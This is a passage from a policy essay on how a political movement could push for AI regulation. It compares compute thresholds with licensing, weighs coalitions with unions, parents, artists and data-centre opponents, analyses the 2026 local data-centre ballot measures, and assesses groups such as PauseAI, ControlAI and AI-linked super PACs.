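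MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the same weakness. It relies on computing thresholds and chip tracking to enforce a halt that MIRI says could last decades, but MIRI concedes that new development methods could make the treaty less effective. An authority could lower the thresholds or replace them with tests of what a model can do.

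The threshold makes it easier to hold legislators to their word than an authority would, because campaigners can publish how each one voted on the number. A legislator can vote for an authority and later cut its budget, or confirm a director who doesn't believe in licences. To prevent this, the movement would have to specify the authority's powers, funding and starting date, then watch its appointments for years.

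| | Fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Licensing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Can a non-expert explain it? | The number, but not the reason for it | Yes, by comparison with medicines |
| Would a win be visible? | When the law passes, but hardly afterwards | Yes, though approvals are hard to judge |
| Does it survive technical change? | Not for long | Yes, if its staff keep up |
| Can a legislator be held to it? | Yes, by one recorded vote | Only with years of attention |

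A movement could demand both a definite rule that campaigners can defend and a way for officials to correct it. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but it lets the European Commission change that threshold and apply the same duties to models below it.

But officials who can tighten a rule can also loosen it, and a president who dislikes the rule can appoint people who will. Legislators could let the authority tighten the threshold on its own but allow only the legislature to loosen it. The legislature would then have to vote every time cheaper computing brought harmless models under the law, and companies could fairly complain whenever it was slow to act.

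### Should the demand include a wider bargain?

Neither bill offers much to someone worried about losing her job. In her essay on jasmi.news, Jasmine Sun argues that people with no influence over AI will use whatever leverage they can find, including blocking data centres that might be built elsewhere anyway. Her "grand bargain" would give those people a reason to accept continued development by answering the public's main fears as well as sharing the gains. She admits she doesn't yet know what the bargain would contain.

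Allen and colleagues make a more philosophical case, which they call power-sharing liberalism. They hold that people flourish only when they can direct their own lives, which requires both helping to make the rules they live under and having the economic means to act. On this view, a government that tested models perfectly but left most people with no economic power would still be governing AI badly. A yearly cheque wouldn't be enough either, because Allen and colleagues want people to keep a place in productive work. Their argument supports a union's right to bargain over AI more than it supports Sanders' dividend.

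They also argue that governments can address both AI's present harms and the risk of extinction. Existing agencies could handle discrimination and unsafe products, while a new body monitored AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

The main objection to a wide bargain is that it ties safety to unrelated aims. Leicht warns of an "everything bagel of populist commitments", and Sun herself has noticed people using AI to justify policies they already wanted, such as Sanders with single-payer healthcare and a tax on billionaires. A senator who would vote for licensing may refuse to transfer half an industry to the public, and a bill combining the two would lose that senator's vote. Separate bills would reduce the problem if unions and safety groups trusted each other enough to campaign for both.

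Some ways of sharing the gains could also weaken safety rules. If every household received a payment based on the value of AI companies, refusing a licence to one of them could make voters poorer. Sanders' commission would have to both protect the fund and restrain the companies that fill it, a conflict much like the one that discredited the Atomic Energy Commission. Sun adds that AI might disrupt many jobs without producing much growth, which would leave little to share when people needed it most.

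A House bill from Sara Jacobs and other Democrats would avoid some of this. Fortune (2026) reported that it would put an excise tax on major AI companies, with a rate that rises automatically when unemployment does, and spend the money on jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care. Voters would have less reason to worry about AI companies' share prices, but the tax would still raise little if the companies had little to tax.

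## Would a broad coalition stay with governing AI or turn against the technology?

A tax that pays for jobs in construction and child care might appeal to a union, but it would do nothing for a novelist whose books trained a model or a family living next to a data centre. A movement big enough to worry Congress would probably need all three groups. Most of its possible members want rules or money, which they could get while AI development continued. Residents near data centres more often want a project stopped, and so far they have won more public votes than either of the other groups.

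### What each partner wants

Most unions want a say in how employers use AI. The contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023 stops studios from forcing writers to use AI but doesn't ban it. The Teamsters have come closer to asking for a halt. They backed two California bills that would have required a human driver in every heavy self-driving lorry, and Governor Newsom vetoed both. Companies could still have developed the software under that rule but would have saved much less money by using it. Construction unions often support data centres because their members build them.

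Parents have campaigned mostly about chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued the company and testified to a Senate committee in September 2025. A month later Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The bill would not restrict frontier training. Parents like Garcia also give the movement witnesses to the harm, which the factory reformers had but a campaign about extinction can't have.

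Artists want companies to ask permission and pay before training models on their work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. Some artists would refuse at any price, but those who would accept a fee need the AI companies to stay in business.

Residents near data centres complain about electricity bills, noise and water. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said people raised bills and data centres "almost every time" he knocked on a door. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the fight against data centres to Black-led groups in Memphis, which challenged pollution from an xAI facility there. It places them in a long tradition of activists who want a say in whether polluting facilities are built in their communities. A town with that power could refuse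 a data centre or get better terms.

On the populist left, Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the big AI companies and also wants to stop data centre construction. He takes the risk of extinction seriously enough to have met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026, as Transformer reported.

The populist right is divided in a similar way. In October 2025, Steve Bannon signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, proposed more ordinary rules that December, which would give parents more control over their children's chatbots and let local governments refuse large data centres.

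People worried about existential risk care most about how companies train frontier models and use them internally. Hardly any of the main demands of the coalition's other members address either. A company could pay artists, exclude children, bargain with its staff and build its data centres in the desert, and still train any model it wanted.

These groups agree most easily that states should stay free to make their own AI laws, since each has a state law it wants to keep or pass. They also tend to agree that companies should pay for the harm they cause. But construction unions and residents oppose each other in many local fights. Sanders' ownership plan would repel most conservatives, and a nationalist may want to stop superintelligence but distrust a treaty with China. Rules against biased AI, popular on the left, look like censorship to parts of the right. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA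 Dollars*, a hostile account, already calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle" and treats Bannon's support as bipartisan cover. A coalition that asked for rules on bias would make the censorship charge easier to believe.

### One coalition or several?

Alex McCoy wants a single coalition against unaccountable corporate power. He told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these the "symptoms" and says the disease is a small group of billionaires concentrating power without guardrails. He would put the people AI has already harmed at the centre of the coalition because he thinks they will fight hardest.

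The fullest version of this case is *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about existential risk. The writer ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance. The writer argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction will also reduce AI companies' profits, so the companies will fight it. Rules on chatbots in schools or on software that denies people health benefits will cost them money too. On this view, everyone who wants any of these rules faces opposition from the same companies, including Anthropic, despite what it says about safety.

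But people with the same opponent may want different things from it. A company facing all these groups has a strong incentive to settle with them separately, starting with the cheapest. It can pay authors, keep children off its chatbot and cover a town's grid costs, and each settlement removes some of the pressure for rules on frontier training. The coalition strategy only works if the partners turn down offers that would satisfy them, or keep campaigning after accepting. Unions have traditions of solidarity that make this possible, but residents who have just stopped a local data centre may feel they have done enough.

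Leicht would rather keep these groups in separate, narrowly focused organisations. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. He argues that a narrow group is less likely to drift from its purpose, and that its mistakes don't hurt every safety researcher in Washington. Such groups could still give the experts some political power on individual bills.

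Encode isn't that narrow, however, since it also co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. In an interview that Qureshi posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, its founder, Sneha Revanur, takes pride in the California and New York frontier laws. Her philosophy for uncertain times is "if you do everything, you will win". Encode is credible because it speaks for young people, and it has used that credibility on whatever AI bill seemed to need it. A copyright group would find it harder to explain to its members why it was lobbying for tests of frontier models. Leicht's plan needs more groups like Encode, with a narrow identity and broad interests, and there may not be many.

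Brendan and Randan Steinhauser are working from the political right to build a cross-party campaign on catastrophic AI risk. Brendan helped build the Tea Party movement, and Randan worked for Betsy DeVos, Trump's first education secretary. Through the Alliance for Secure AI, they recruit Republicans, parents and faith leaders. They assume that conservatives will accept the case for regulating superintelligence if they hear it from other conservatives. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, they defend data centre protests as a way to build a coalition that will lead to such regulation. Their interviewer, Liron Shapira, doubts that protests and step-by-step legislation will produce it in time.

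A cross-party campaign would have to keep some distance from Sanders and Guardrails Alliance if their support put Republicans off. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that it wouldn't put them off, because adopting a popular cause improves a politician's standing without making the cause less popular. Trump retreated on tariffs and on his immigration crackdown in Minneapolis under fierce partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. When Sanders opposed a brand of surveillance camera, many conservatives said they disliked him but agreed.

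The tariff example is good evidence that partisan pressure can move a president, but tariffs raised shop prices, while few voters have felt the lack of a frontier AI law. Climate policy is a harder case for the argument, because clean energy polled well for years while Republican politicians moved away from it. Garrison may be right about data centres and wrong about safety audits, which voters care about much less.

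### Should a movement open with extinction?

John Sherman worries mainly about extinction, but he thinks the movement has to "take side roads" to that issue, through people's concerns about their children and their electricity bills. McCoy agrees that talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest. He adds that people who are worried about their jobs may also believe in Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

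Some potential allies don't believe AI poses an extinction risk. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, accepts that AI's problems are widespread and multiplying, but says none of them "involves a digital demon that kills us all". A campaign that opened with extinction would ask people like him to endorse a claim they consider false.

In a randomised trial in March 2026, Social Change Lab gave 3,467 British adults material about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored highest, at 100 on the index. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores compare the harms with one another and don't show what percentage of people would act. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

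Anyone planning to recruit people by warning of extinction should take this result seriously, but its implications for a movement to govern AI are less clear. Environmental damage is a good reason to oppose a data centre, but it gives people little reason to support audits of frontier models, since a model that passes an audit would use just as much electricity as before. The most effective recruiting message may therefore draw people into opposing data centres rather than governing AI. The trial also took place in Britain, where people may see the environmental costs of AI differently from Americans who expect their own bills to rise.

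Guardrails Alliance held focus groups in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa before the 2026 midterms to find out whether people were angry about data centres themselves or about AI. Shaunna Thomas told Holzman that it was both, because the data centres people opposed most were the ones built specifically for AI. The group then tested several framings and advised Democrats to tell voters that "AI oligarchs" are out of step with a supermajority of the public. If she is right, a campaign can shift opposition from data centres to AI companies more easily than the Social Change Lab scores suggest. But the evidence is weak, because the focus groups were small and run by an organisation that already wanted to make this argument.

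Others think a movement against extinction has to mention extinction. The founder of Sapiens First makes that case in *a political movement will save us from extinction*, arguing that superintelligence is extremely near and American politics isn't ready. Someone who joined because she was worried about her water supply has no particular reason to support a treaty on training runs, so the movement's leaders would have to persuade her again.

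80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* gives a different reason for candour. It says most people already want AI developed more carefully, but a government would stop a race to superintelligence only if the risk were among the public's top two or three priorities. It advises readers to be plain about their fears with friends and colleagues. Politicians particularly dread being blamed for a disaster they were warned about, so a clear warning could matter later even if few people act on it now.

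A coalition may be able to campaign on both extinction and everyday harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. This answers the old complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the present, but not Leicht's opposite fear that campaigning on everyday harms will push extinction off the agenda. Nobody seems to have tested that, and an online experiment probably couldn't, because he expects it to happen over years inside an organisation.

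A politician can also voice alarm about AI without making a demand. As mayor, Mamdani called the situation "incredibly alarming" in September 2026, but *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad* (Edwards, 2026) noted that he was not too specific about how the city could act.

### How a movement gets captured

A movement can be captured without anyone plotting a takeover. Suppose a safety group starts a coalition with 1,000 of its own supporters and 9,000 people who joined because of data centres. A frontier AI bill might take three years and fail, while a town can vote on a data centre in six months. If each local win attracts 2,000 new members, nearly all of them interested in data centres, then after five wins the coalition has 20,000 members and the safety supporters' share has fallen from 10% to about 5%.

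The coalition's staff need volunteers and donations every month, and a string of victories brings in both. They also need activities for members, which Leicht points out safety campaigners have trouble providing. So the staff plan another town vote. The group can keep its original mission statement, but it no longer does much to carry it out.

Leicht thinks something similar has already happened among the professionals. In *the flood*, he describes how safety groups rejected a draft preemption deal that offered real safety gains. ARI went further and ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors. By his account, the campaign ignored the draft's effect on safety and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings.

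In the advertisements, ARI, a safety group, used its allies' arguments in public, but it had not necessarily adopted their aims. The state laws at stake included the frontier safety laws that such groups had worked for, so ARI could have opposed the deal purely on safety grounds and still judged that voters would care more about shootings. The main harm may come later, because supporters recruited by those advertisements would have no reason to accept a better safety deal that contained some preemption.

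### What voters did to data centres

The campaign against data centres is a harder test because it involves far more people than any safety group and has won almost everywhere. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers counted up to 47 measures, with similar results.

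Much of the coverage treated these votes as bans. Capital B wrote that voters banned construction or halted all planned facilities in every measure but one. Slade, Stockton and colleagues called all of the measures moratoriums in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) said in its headline that all ten states had voted for bans, though the article counted at least six places that had done so. The Cato Institute objected that the measures ranged from bans and moratoriums to rules on zoning and approval.

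Whether voters were asking to govern construction or to halt it depends on whether they backed an approval rule or a ban. An approval rule is a form of governing because a company can still build if it meets the conditions or persuades the town, while a ban stops the company whatever it offers. A moratorium could become either, depending on what the town does during the pause.

Ohio held about half of the votes, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists each one. Excluding recalls of local officials, the Ohio votes divide as follows.

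| Type of measure in Ohio | Number | Vote for the stricter side | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | 3 | 76–82% | Halts construction in the town |
| Ban above a power limit | 8 | 61–80% | Halts large sites, allows small ones |
| Vote on a particular site or deal | 5 | At least 79% | Blocks one project's land or contract |
| Approval, zoning or incentive rule | 4 | 53–87% | Governs construction |
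| Advisory question | 1 | 87% | Not binding |
| Moratorium | 0 | – | – |

Cato is right that the measures varied, but 16 of the 20 binding measures in Ohio were bans, power limits or votes against a particular project. Only four set conditions for building.

The answer depends on whether the eight power limits count as regulation or as bans. Seven are set at 25 megawatts and one, in Urbana, at 7.5. National Law Review calls such rules targeted because they allow what most people would consider a normal data centre and block giant "hyperscale" campuses. Henry, in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*, reports that a 25-megawatt limit would prevent most modern data centres. Both descriptions can be true. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* says OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which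 would fit. A one-gigawatt campus would be 40 times the 25-megawatt limit, so for the largest AI projects the limit is a ban. Critics also complain that the number has no clear technical basis and relies on outdated figures for the average data centre. Thresholds for training computation have much the same problem.

The approval rules did worse at the polls than the bans, with one exception. Sprigg's new zoning review got 53%, Grove City's requirement for a citywide vote on large developments got 54.6%, and Monroe Township's zoning review got 60%. The three bans on all data centres each got at least 76%. The industry's one clear win was also over an approval rule. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected compulsory public hearings for large industrial projects.

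These were different towns, and the weaker rules also covered other kinds of development, so some voters may have been protecting a warehouse or a factory. The exception, in the village of Perry, is more encouraging for people who want AI governed. Its measure set noise limits and required developers seeking tax incentives to post a bond backing their promises on jobs and tax revenue. It won 87% of the vote, more than any ban in the state. Voters seem happy to support a rule if it's aimed at data centres and makes the company pay for breaking its promises.

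Who drafted the measures probably matters too. Conserve Ohio, a coalition of lawyers and residents, helped more than a dozen communities draft theirs, which may explain why the same 25-megawatt figure keeps appearing. The group wants to put that limit into the state constitution. If another organisation had offered those towns a draft like Perry's, their laws might have been rather different.

Other states used a wider mix of measures. Some places adopted short moratoriums, such as 180 days, to give themselves time to write rules. One of the Kansas measures imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

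None of this has stopped much AI development yet. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed just three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects 38 gigawatts to come online by 2027.

The residents' campaign against data centres only partly confirms Leicht's fear. It often does ask for a halt, but nobody captured it, because it was never a safety movement. Safety groups that join it for its numbers risk becoming a small part of someone else's campaign.

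### If the company builds somewhere else

Cato says Sanders took the November results as a reason to call for a national ban on data centres. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) reports that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a nationwide moratorium earlier in the year. Sanders argued in December 2025 that a moratorium would give democracy a chance to catch up. That is an argument for governing AI, provided the moratorium ends once the rules exist.

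The usual objection to blocking data centres is that construction moves elsewhere. Cato thinks local communities should be free to reject them, but warns that those communities will lose the economic benefits and that smaller American firms may run short of computing power. It points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia and to Elon Musk's renewed interest in data centres in space. Of the two, only Malaysia is already a real alternative.

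Moving a data center elsewhere affects each member of the coalition differently. Residents who objected to the noise get what they wanted, while construction workers lose the job. Parents and artists will notice no difference, since a chatbot works the same wherever its servers are. People who fear extinction face the same risk as before, and the servers may now be in a country where American inspectors can't go. A national ban would stop companies from playing one town off against another, but would give them a stronger reason to leave the country.

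The bans may even help some of the biggest companies they were meant to restrain. National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will face less competition and charge higher rents as new ones become harder to build. An AI company that already has plenty of approved capacity could gain an advantage over its rivals.

### The case for joining the fight anyway

People who block data centres often have no other way to influence AI. In Trenton, Ohio, residents collected 336 valid signatures for a ban, equal to more than a quarter of the votes cast in the previous city election, but the council did not certify the petition for the ballot. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court ordered a vote. The ban passed with 80% of the vote.

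Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that in Mason, Michigan, residents tried to force a vote on a data centre ordinance they thought too weak. The council repealed the ordinance to avoid the vote, and the mayor said the council could pass the same one again at its next meeting. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents couldn't hold a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. MultiState observed that after Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, communities across the country turned to local ballots instead.

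This is a convincing explanation of why people reach for a ban, and it suggests that some of them would settle for less if they were offered a real say earlier. But it doesn't make a ban an effective way to govern frontier models, and a town's say over a local data center doesn't extend to what the company trains elsewhere.

Campaigners can also use a halt as a bargaining position. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, distinguishes bans from moratoriums that allow time to write better protections. A Minnesota bill described in the Rockefeller Institute's *updates on the cloud more moratoriums on data centers* (2026) would have imposed such a moratorium, blocking permits for data centres of 100 megawatts or more until the state's utility regulator delivered a full report, and until at least July 2027.

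A threat works in bargaining only if somebody can withdraw it in return for a concession. Officials can lift a moratorium, and Grove City's voters can approve a project if the developer improves its offer. Nobody can negotiate over the Kansas ban without winning another public vote. Towns also bargain over local matters. A developer can offer to pay for a substation, but a city council has no power to accept frontier safety audits in exchange for a permit. A state or Congress could make that trade, which is the best argument for a moratorium at those levels instead of leaving the fight to towns.

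McCoy's last argument is that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that turn up will shape the law. He warned that if the safety community doesn't take part in ordinary politics, "its concerns will be left out". Trahan's retreat on preemption, which followed objections from unions, consumer advocates and state lawmakers, gives this some support. The Democrats' midterm victory must have helped too, and it isn't clear how much of the change came from organised pressure.

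New York's example suggests that regulating AI and opposing data centres don't have to compete as causes. In July 2026, a few months after signing the RAISE Act, Governor Hochul issued the country's first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centres, S&P Global reported.

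## Which organisations could carry such a movement, and who would pay for them?

Governor Hochul could act on both AI safety and data centres because a governor can sign bills and issue orders. People outside government need an organisation that outlasts a protest or election, and money to run it. The possible organisations range from PauseAI's British branch, which has about 20 regular volunteers, to a super PAC network that reported raising $125 million.

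### What each form can do

| Form | Who decides | Its particular strength | Why people stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer protest group | Small executive team, with some local freedom | Shows commitment in public | Friends, conviction, a job to do |
| Citizen lobbying | Staff | Combines briefings with letters from constituents | Little holds them, but little is asked |
| Youth advocacy | Founder and staff | Speaks for the people who will live with AI longest | Training and contacts, until they grow up |
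| Union or professional body | Elected leaders | Can bargain, and a union can strike | Contracts, legal help, professional standing |
| City coalition | Member organisations | Brings several local groups to one legislator | They already belong to a member group |
| AI company employees | Each employee | Can withhold work the company needs | Colleagues and pay |
| Consumer boycott | Whoever starts it | Costs a company sales | Very little |
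| Nonprofit with super PACs | Directors and large donors | Can spend unlimited sums on elections | It needs no members |
| Political party | Members, leaders and candidates | Can win seats or take votes from a rival | Loyalty and the hope of office |

### Protesters

PauseAI began in 2023 as an online chat server and now has national groups in more than 15 countries. A paid executive team runs it and reports to a board. Each national group chooses its own activities but must follow a common mission and message, and the central organisation can stop it using the name. This is a sensible defence against movement capture. It also seems to leave supporters with little formal power over what they campaign for, so a member who wants to add data centres to the demand may have to do it elsewhere.

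PauseAI says about 200 people apply to volunteer every month, but applications are a poor measure of activity. Joseph Miller, who leads the British branch, said in the discussion under *One year of PauseAI UK* that about 20 volunteers there spend more than three hours a month on work behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 turn up fairly reliably when asked. The branch's largest march, organised with Pull the Plug in February 2026, drew around 300 people.

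The branch has had more influence than one would expect from those numbers. Sixty-three politicians signed its open letter to Google DeepMind. The branch also helped arrange a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, and Miller believes three MPs used its notes in their speeches. One of those MPs later tabled an amendment the branch had proposed. Only two MPs and one peer attended its film screening in Parliament.

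All this costs about £100,000 a year, according to Miller, and PauseAI's global organisation could promise to pay only until the end of June 2026. The global organisation had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and in mid-2026 it had only enough money to last until October.

### Has ControlAI won over a hundred parliamentarians?

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, relies mainly on its staff, who draft policy, brief legislators in person and give citizens an online tool for writing to their representatives. Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, says more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States sent over 160,000 messages this way. The group had fewer than 15 staff.

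ControlAI also says that more than 100 "cross-party UK parliamentarians" support its campaign. In May 2026, its *Campaign Statement* listed 120 people, counting one MP who appeared twice only once: 44 MPs, 44 members of the House of Lords and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The claim is therefore true if the devolved legislatures count, but only 88 of the people were from Westminster. The 44 MPs made up just under 7% of the House of Commons.

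The list was probably slightly out of date, since lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, reports 125 supporters by 5 May, 93 of them at Westminster.

It matters more what these politicians signed. The statement says superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It doesn't ask for a ban, so an MP who wants AI governed rather than halted can sign it comfortably. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, also wants "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

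ControlAI has since gone much further than the statement. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a bill that ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. The bill would make developing superintelligence in Britain a crime punishable by prison. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, and the signatories might not all vote for this one.

Still, ControlAI collected its signatures quickly. lgonza compares it with eight other British campaigns. The closest, a climate campaign called Zero Hour, gained the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gained 125 in 16 months, by lgonza's count, with about three staff working on Parliament. The comparison comes from members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded, which they disclose. They also count from December 2024, while ControlAI's *What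 We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* counts meetings from September. Over 20 months the rate would be 75 a year, still well above Zero Hour's.

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a slower campaign in the same comparison, began in 2005 and got the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. It persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. The campaign took about three years even though Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff and most MPs already accepted the issue, so ControlAI's failure to get a law passed in its first two years is weak evidence against its method.

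ControlAI's results also suggest that politicians can be moved without public pressure. Nearly half of the politicians it briefed who weren't already supporters went on to sign, though those who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with only five to ten signatures. But signing a statement carries very little risk for an MP, and constituents' letters may matter more for much riskier decisions, such as voting against the party leadership.

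### People who already have something to withhold

Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign against a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring software. Voters rejected the measure. Encode's later work on state AI bills has depended more on staff who can draft and testify than on large numbers of students. A youth group also loses even its most loyal members as they grow older.

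Unions are far bigger. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) reports about 1.8 million members, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA about 160,000. They collect dues, elect leaders and give members a reason to stay that doesn't depend on an interest in AI. Elmore, in *AMA*, says PauseAI's American branch works with SAG-AFTRA representatives to add extinction risk to the union's concerns, which are mostly about digital copies of performers. This gives a small group access to a large one, but it doesn't commit the union's members to anything.

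The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, founded in 2026, has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It brings together an effective altruism group at Carnegie Mellon University, the Pitt Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. On paper, it has about 2,000 union members, a hundred times the number of regular volunteers in PauseAI's British branch. But these members joined their unions for better pay and conditions, while the coalition wants a treaty on AI. Its main advantage is that a senator from Pennsylvania is more likely to meet with local unions than with a visiting expert.

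AI company employees have the most direct leverage. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within days. Reinstating him also helped protect a valuable share sale, whereas a threat to leave over safety would put the same shares at risk. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter had no organisation to hold them to any further action, and an employee who resigns in protest loses that leverage.

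A boycott needs even less organisation. QuitGPT, which began in early 2026, asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because of Greg Brockman's political donations. If 100,000 people paying $20 a month stayed away for a year, OpenAI would lose $24 million in sales. A boycott can embarrass a company well before it reaches that scale. But customers can come back without telling anyone, and organisers can't tell from a count of pledges how many people actually cancelled.

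A political party can put pressure on politicians without winning many seats. In 2015 UKIP received 12.6% of the British vote and one seat, but fear of losing voters to it had already helped push the Conservatives into promising a referendum on EU membership. A party for AI safety would need positions on tax and immigration too, and each would lose it supporters. In the United States it would also risk splitting the vote and helping the candidate it liked least. In New York it could avoid this by nominating another party's candidate, which the state allows.

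### Turning people out or training them to organise

An organisation can have a long list of supporters and still be weak. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes mobilising from organising. Mobilisers ask as many people as possible to do something easy, such as sending an email or joining a march, and let them choose how much to do. Organisers give people responsibility and train them to lead others. Han compared local branches of two national associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors, and found that the most active branches did both.

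Marshall Ganz, who worked for the United Farm Workers before teaching at Harvard, made this kind of organising familiar to American campaigns. In a house meeting, for instance, a supporter invites friends to her home, and the organiser looks for people there who will host the next one, so the meetings can continue after the organiser leaves.

Personal ties matter most when taking part is hard. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. Nearly all of them believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants. Advertising can persuade more people to believe in a cause, but it can't create these ties between them.

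By this standard, ControlAI mobilises. Its supporters write when it gives them a reason and a tool, but they don't need to recruit anybody. Super PACs mostly neither mobilise nor organise, because their advertisements ask people only to vote. A union can organise very well, but even a large one works more like ControlAI if its members only pay dues and receive emails.

PauseAI is trying to organise by training volunteers to start groups and then train others. About 80 people from 15 countries attended its conference in Brussels in February 2026, and some of them founded a Belgian branch within weeks. The French branch has more than 100 paying members, its own staff and ten local groups that it started in about six months. PauseAI also mobilises, with an email tool much like ControlAI's.

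The British branch is a less clear case. It holds social events and has volunteers who founded local groups, but *One year of PauseAI UK* predicts that AI progress will drive most of the branch's growth, as worried people search for a group and find PauseAI. That may bring in many people, but someone still has to give them work to do and a reason to return.

Miller hopes to recruit 10,000 dedicated volunteers, enough to lobby every MP constantly. With present funding, he estimates about a 20% chance of reaching that number before AI transforms society. Starting from 20 volunteers, the branch would need nine years if each volunteer trained one more every year and nobody left. Paid organisers could shorten this considerably, and Miller thinks ten staff would raise the chance to about 50%.

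### How a nonprofit and its super PACs fit together

Most of the money in AI politics goes to networks that combine American "social welfare" nonprofits with super PACs. The nonprofits can lobby without limit and run advertisements about issues, and they don't have to publish their donors' names. They can also spend on elections as long as that isn't their main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of their spending. Super PACs can spend everything on elections but have to report their donors. If a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the report may show only the nonprofit's name.

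Leading the Future and its rival Public First each have a nonprofit, a central super PAC and separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans (HR NEWS, 2026). Leading the Future's party super PACs are Think Big and American Mission, and its nonprofit is Build American AI. Public First's are Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values; its nonprofit is Public First Action. A voter who sees an advertisement from one of these party super PACs can't easily tell that a sister committee is helping the other party.

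| Group | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman |
| Public First | $40 million from Anthropic, smaller sums from Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, the AFT and the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) |
| Tomorrow Together | Apparently Democratic donors |

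These figures come from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The four donors to Leading the Future gave $75 million, more than half of the $140 million that Transformer says the network claims to have raised. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter rules on political money, told Scripps News that the network was "a really small group of people". The Brockmans' gift alone would fund PauseAI for 83 years at the $300,000 a year it says it needs to survive.

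Public First isn't much broader. Scripps News reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Guardrails Alliance has a wider base than either, because the AFT and the AAUP have members who elect their leaders. But it isn't a membership organisation itself, and a teacher whose union gives it money may never have heard of it. Tomorrow Together comes from inside the Democratic Party. Rob Flaherty, one of the group's leaders, worked on Kamala Harris' 2024 presidential campaign.

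The Dossier has accused Humans First of astroturfing. Federal lists of super PAC donors can't settle the charge, because Humans First is an advocacy group rather than a super PAC. The group could answer it most simply by publishing its own list of donors.

### When an AI company pays for AI regulation

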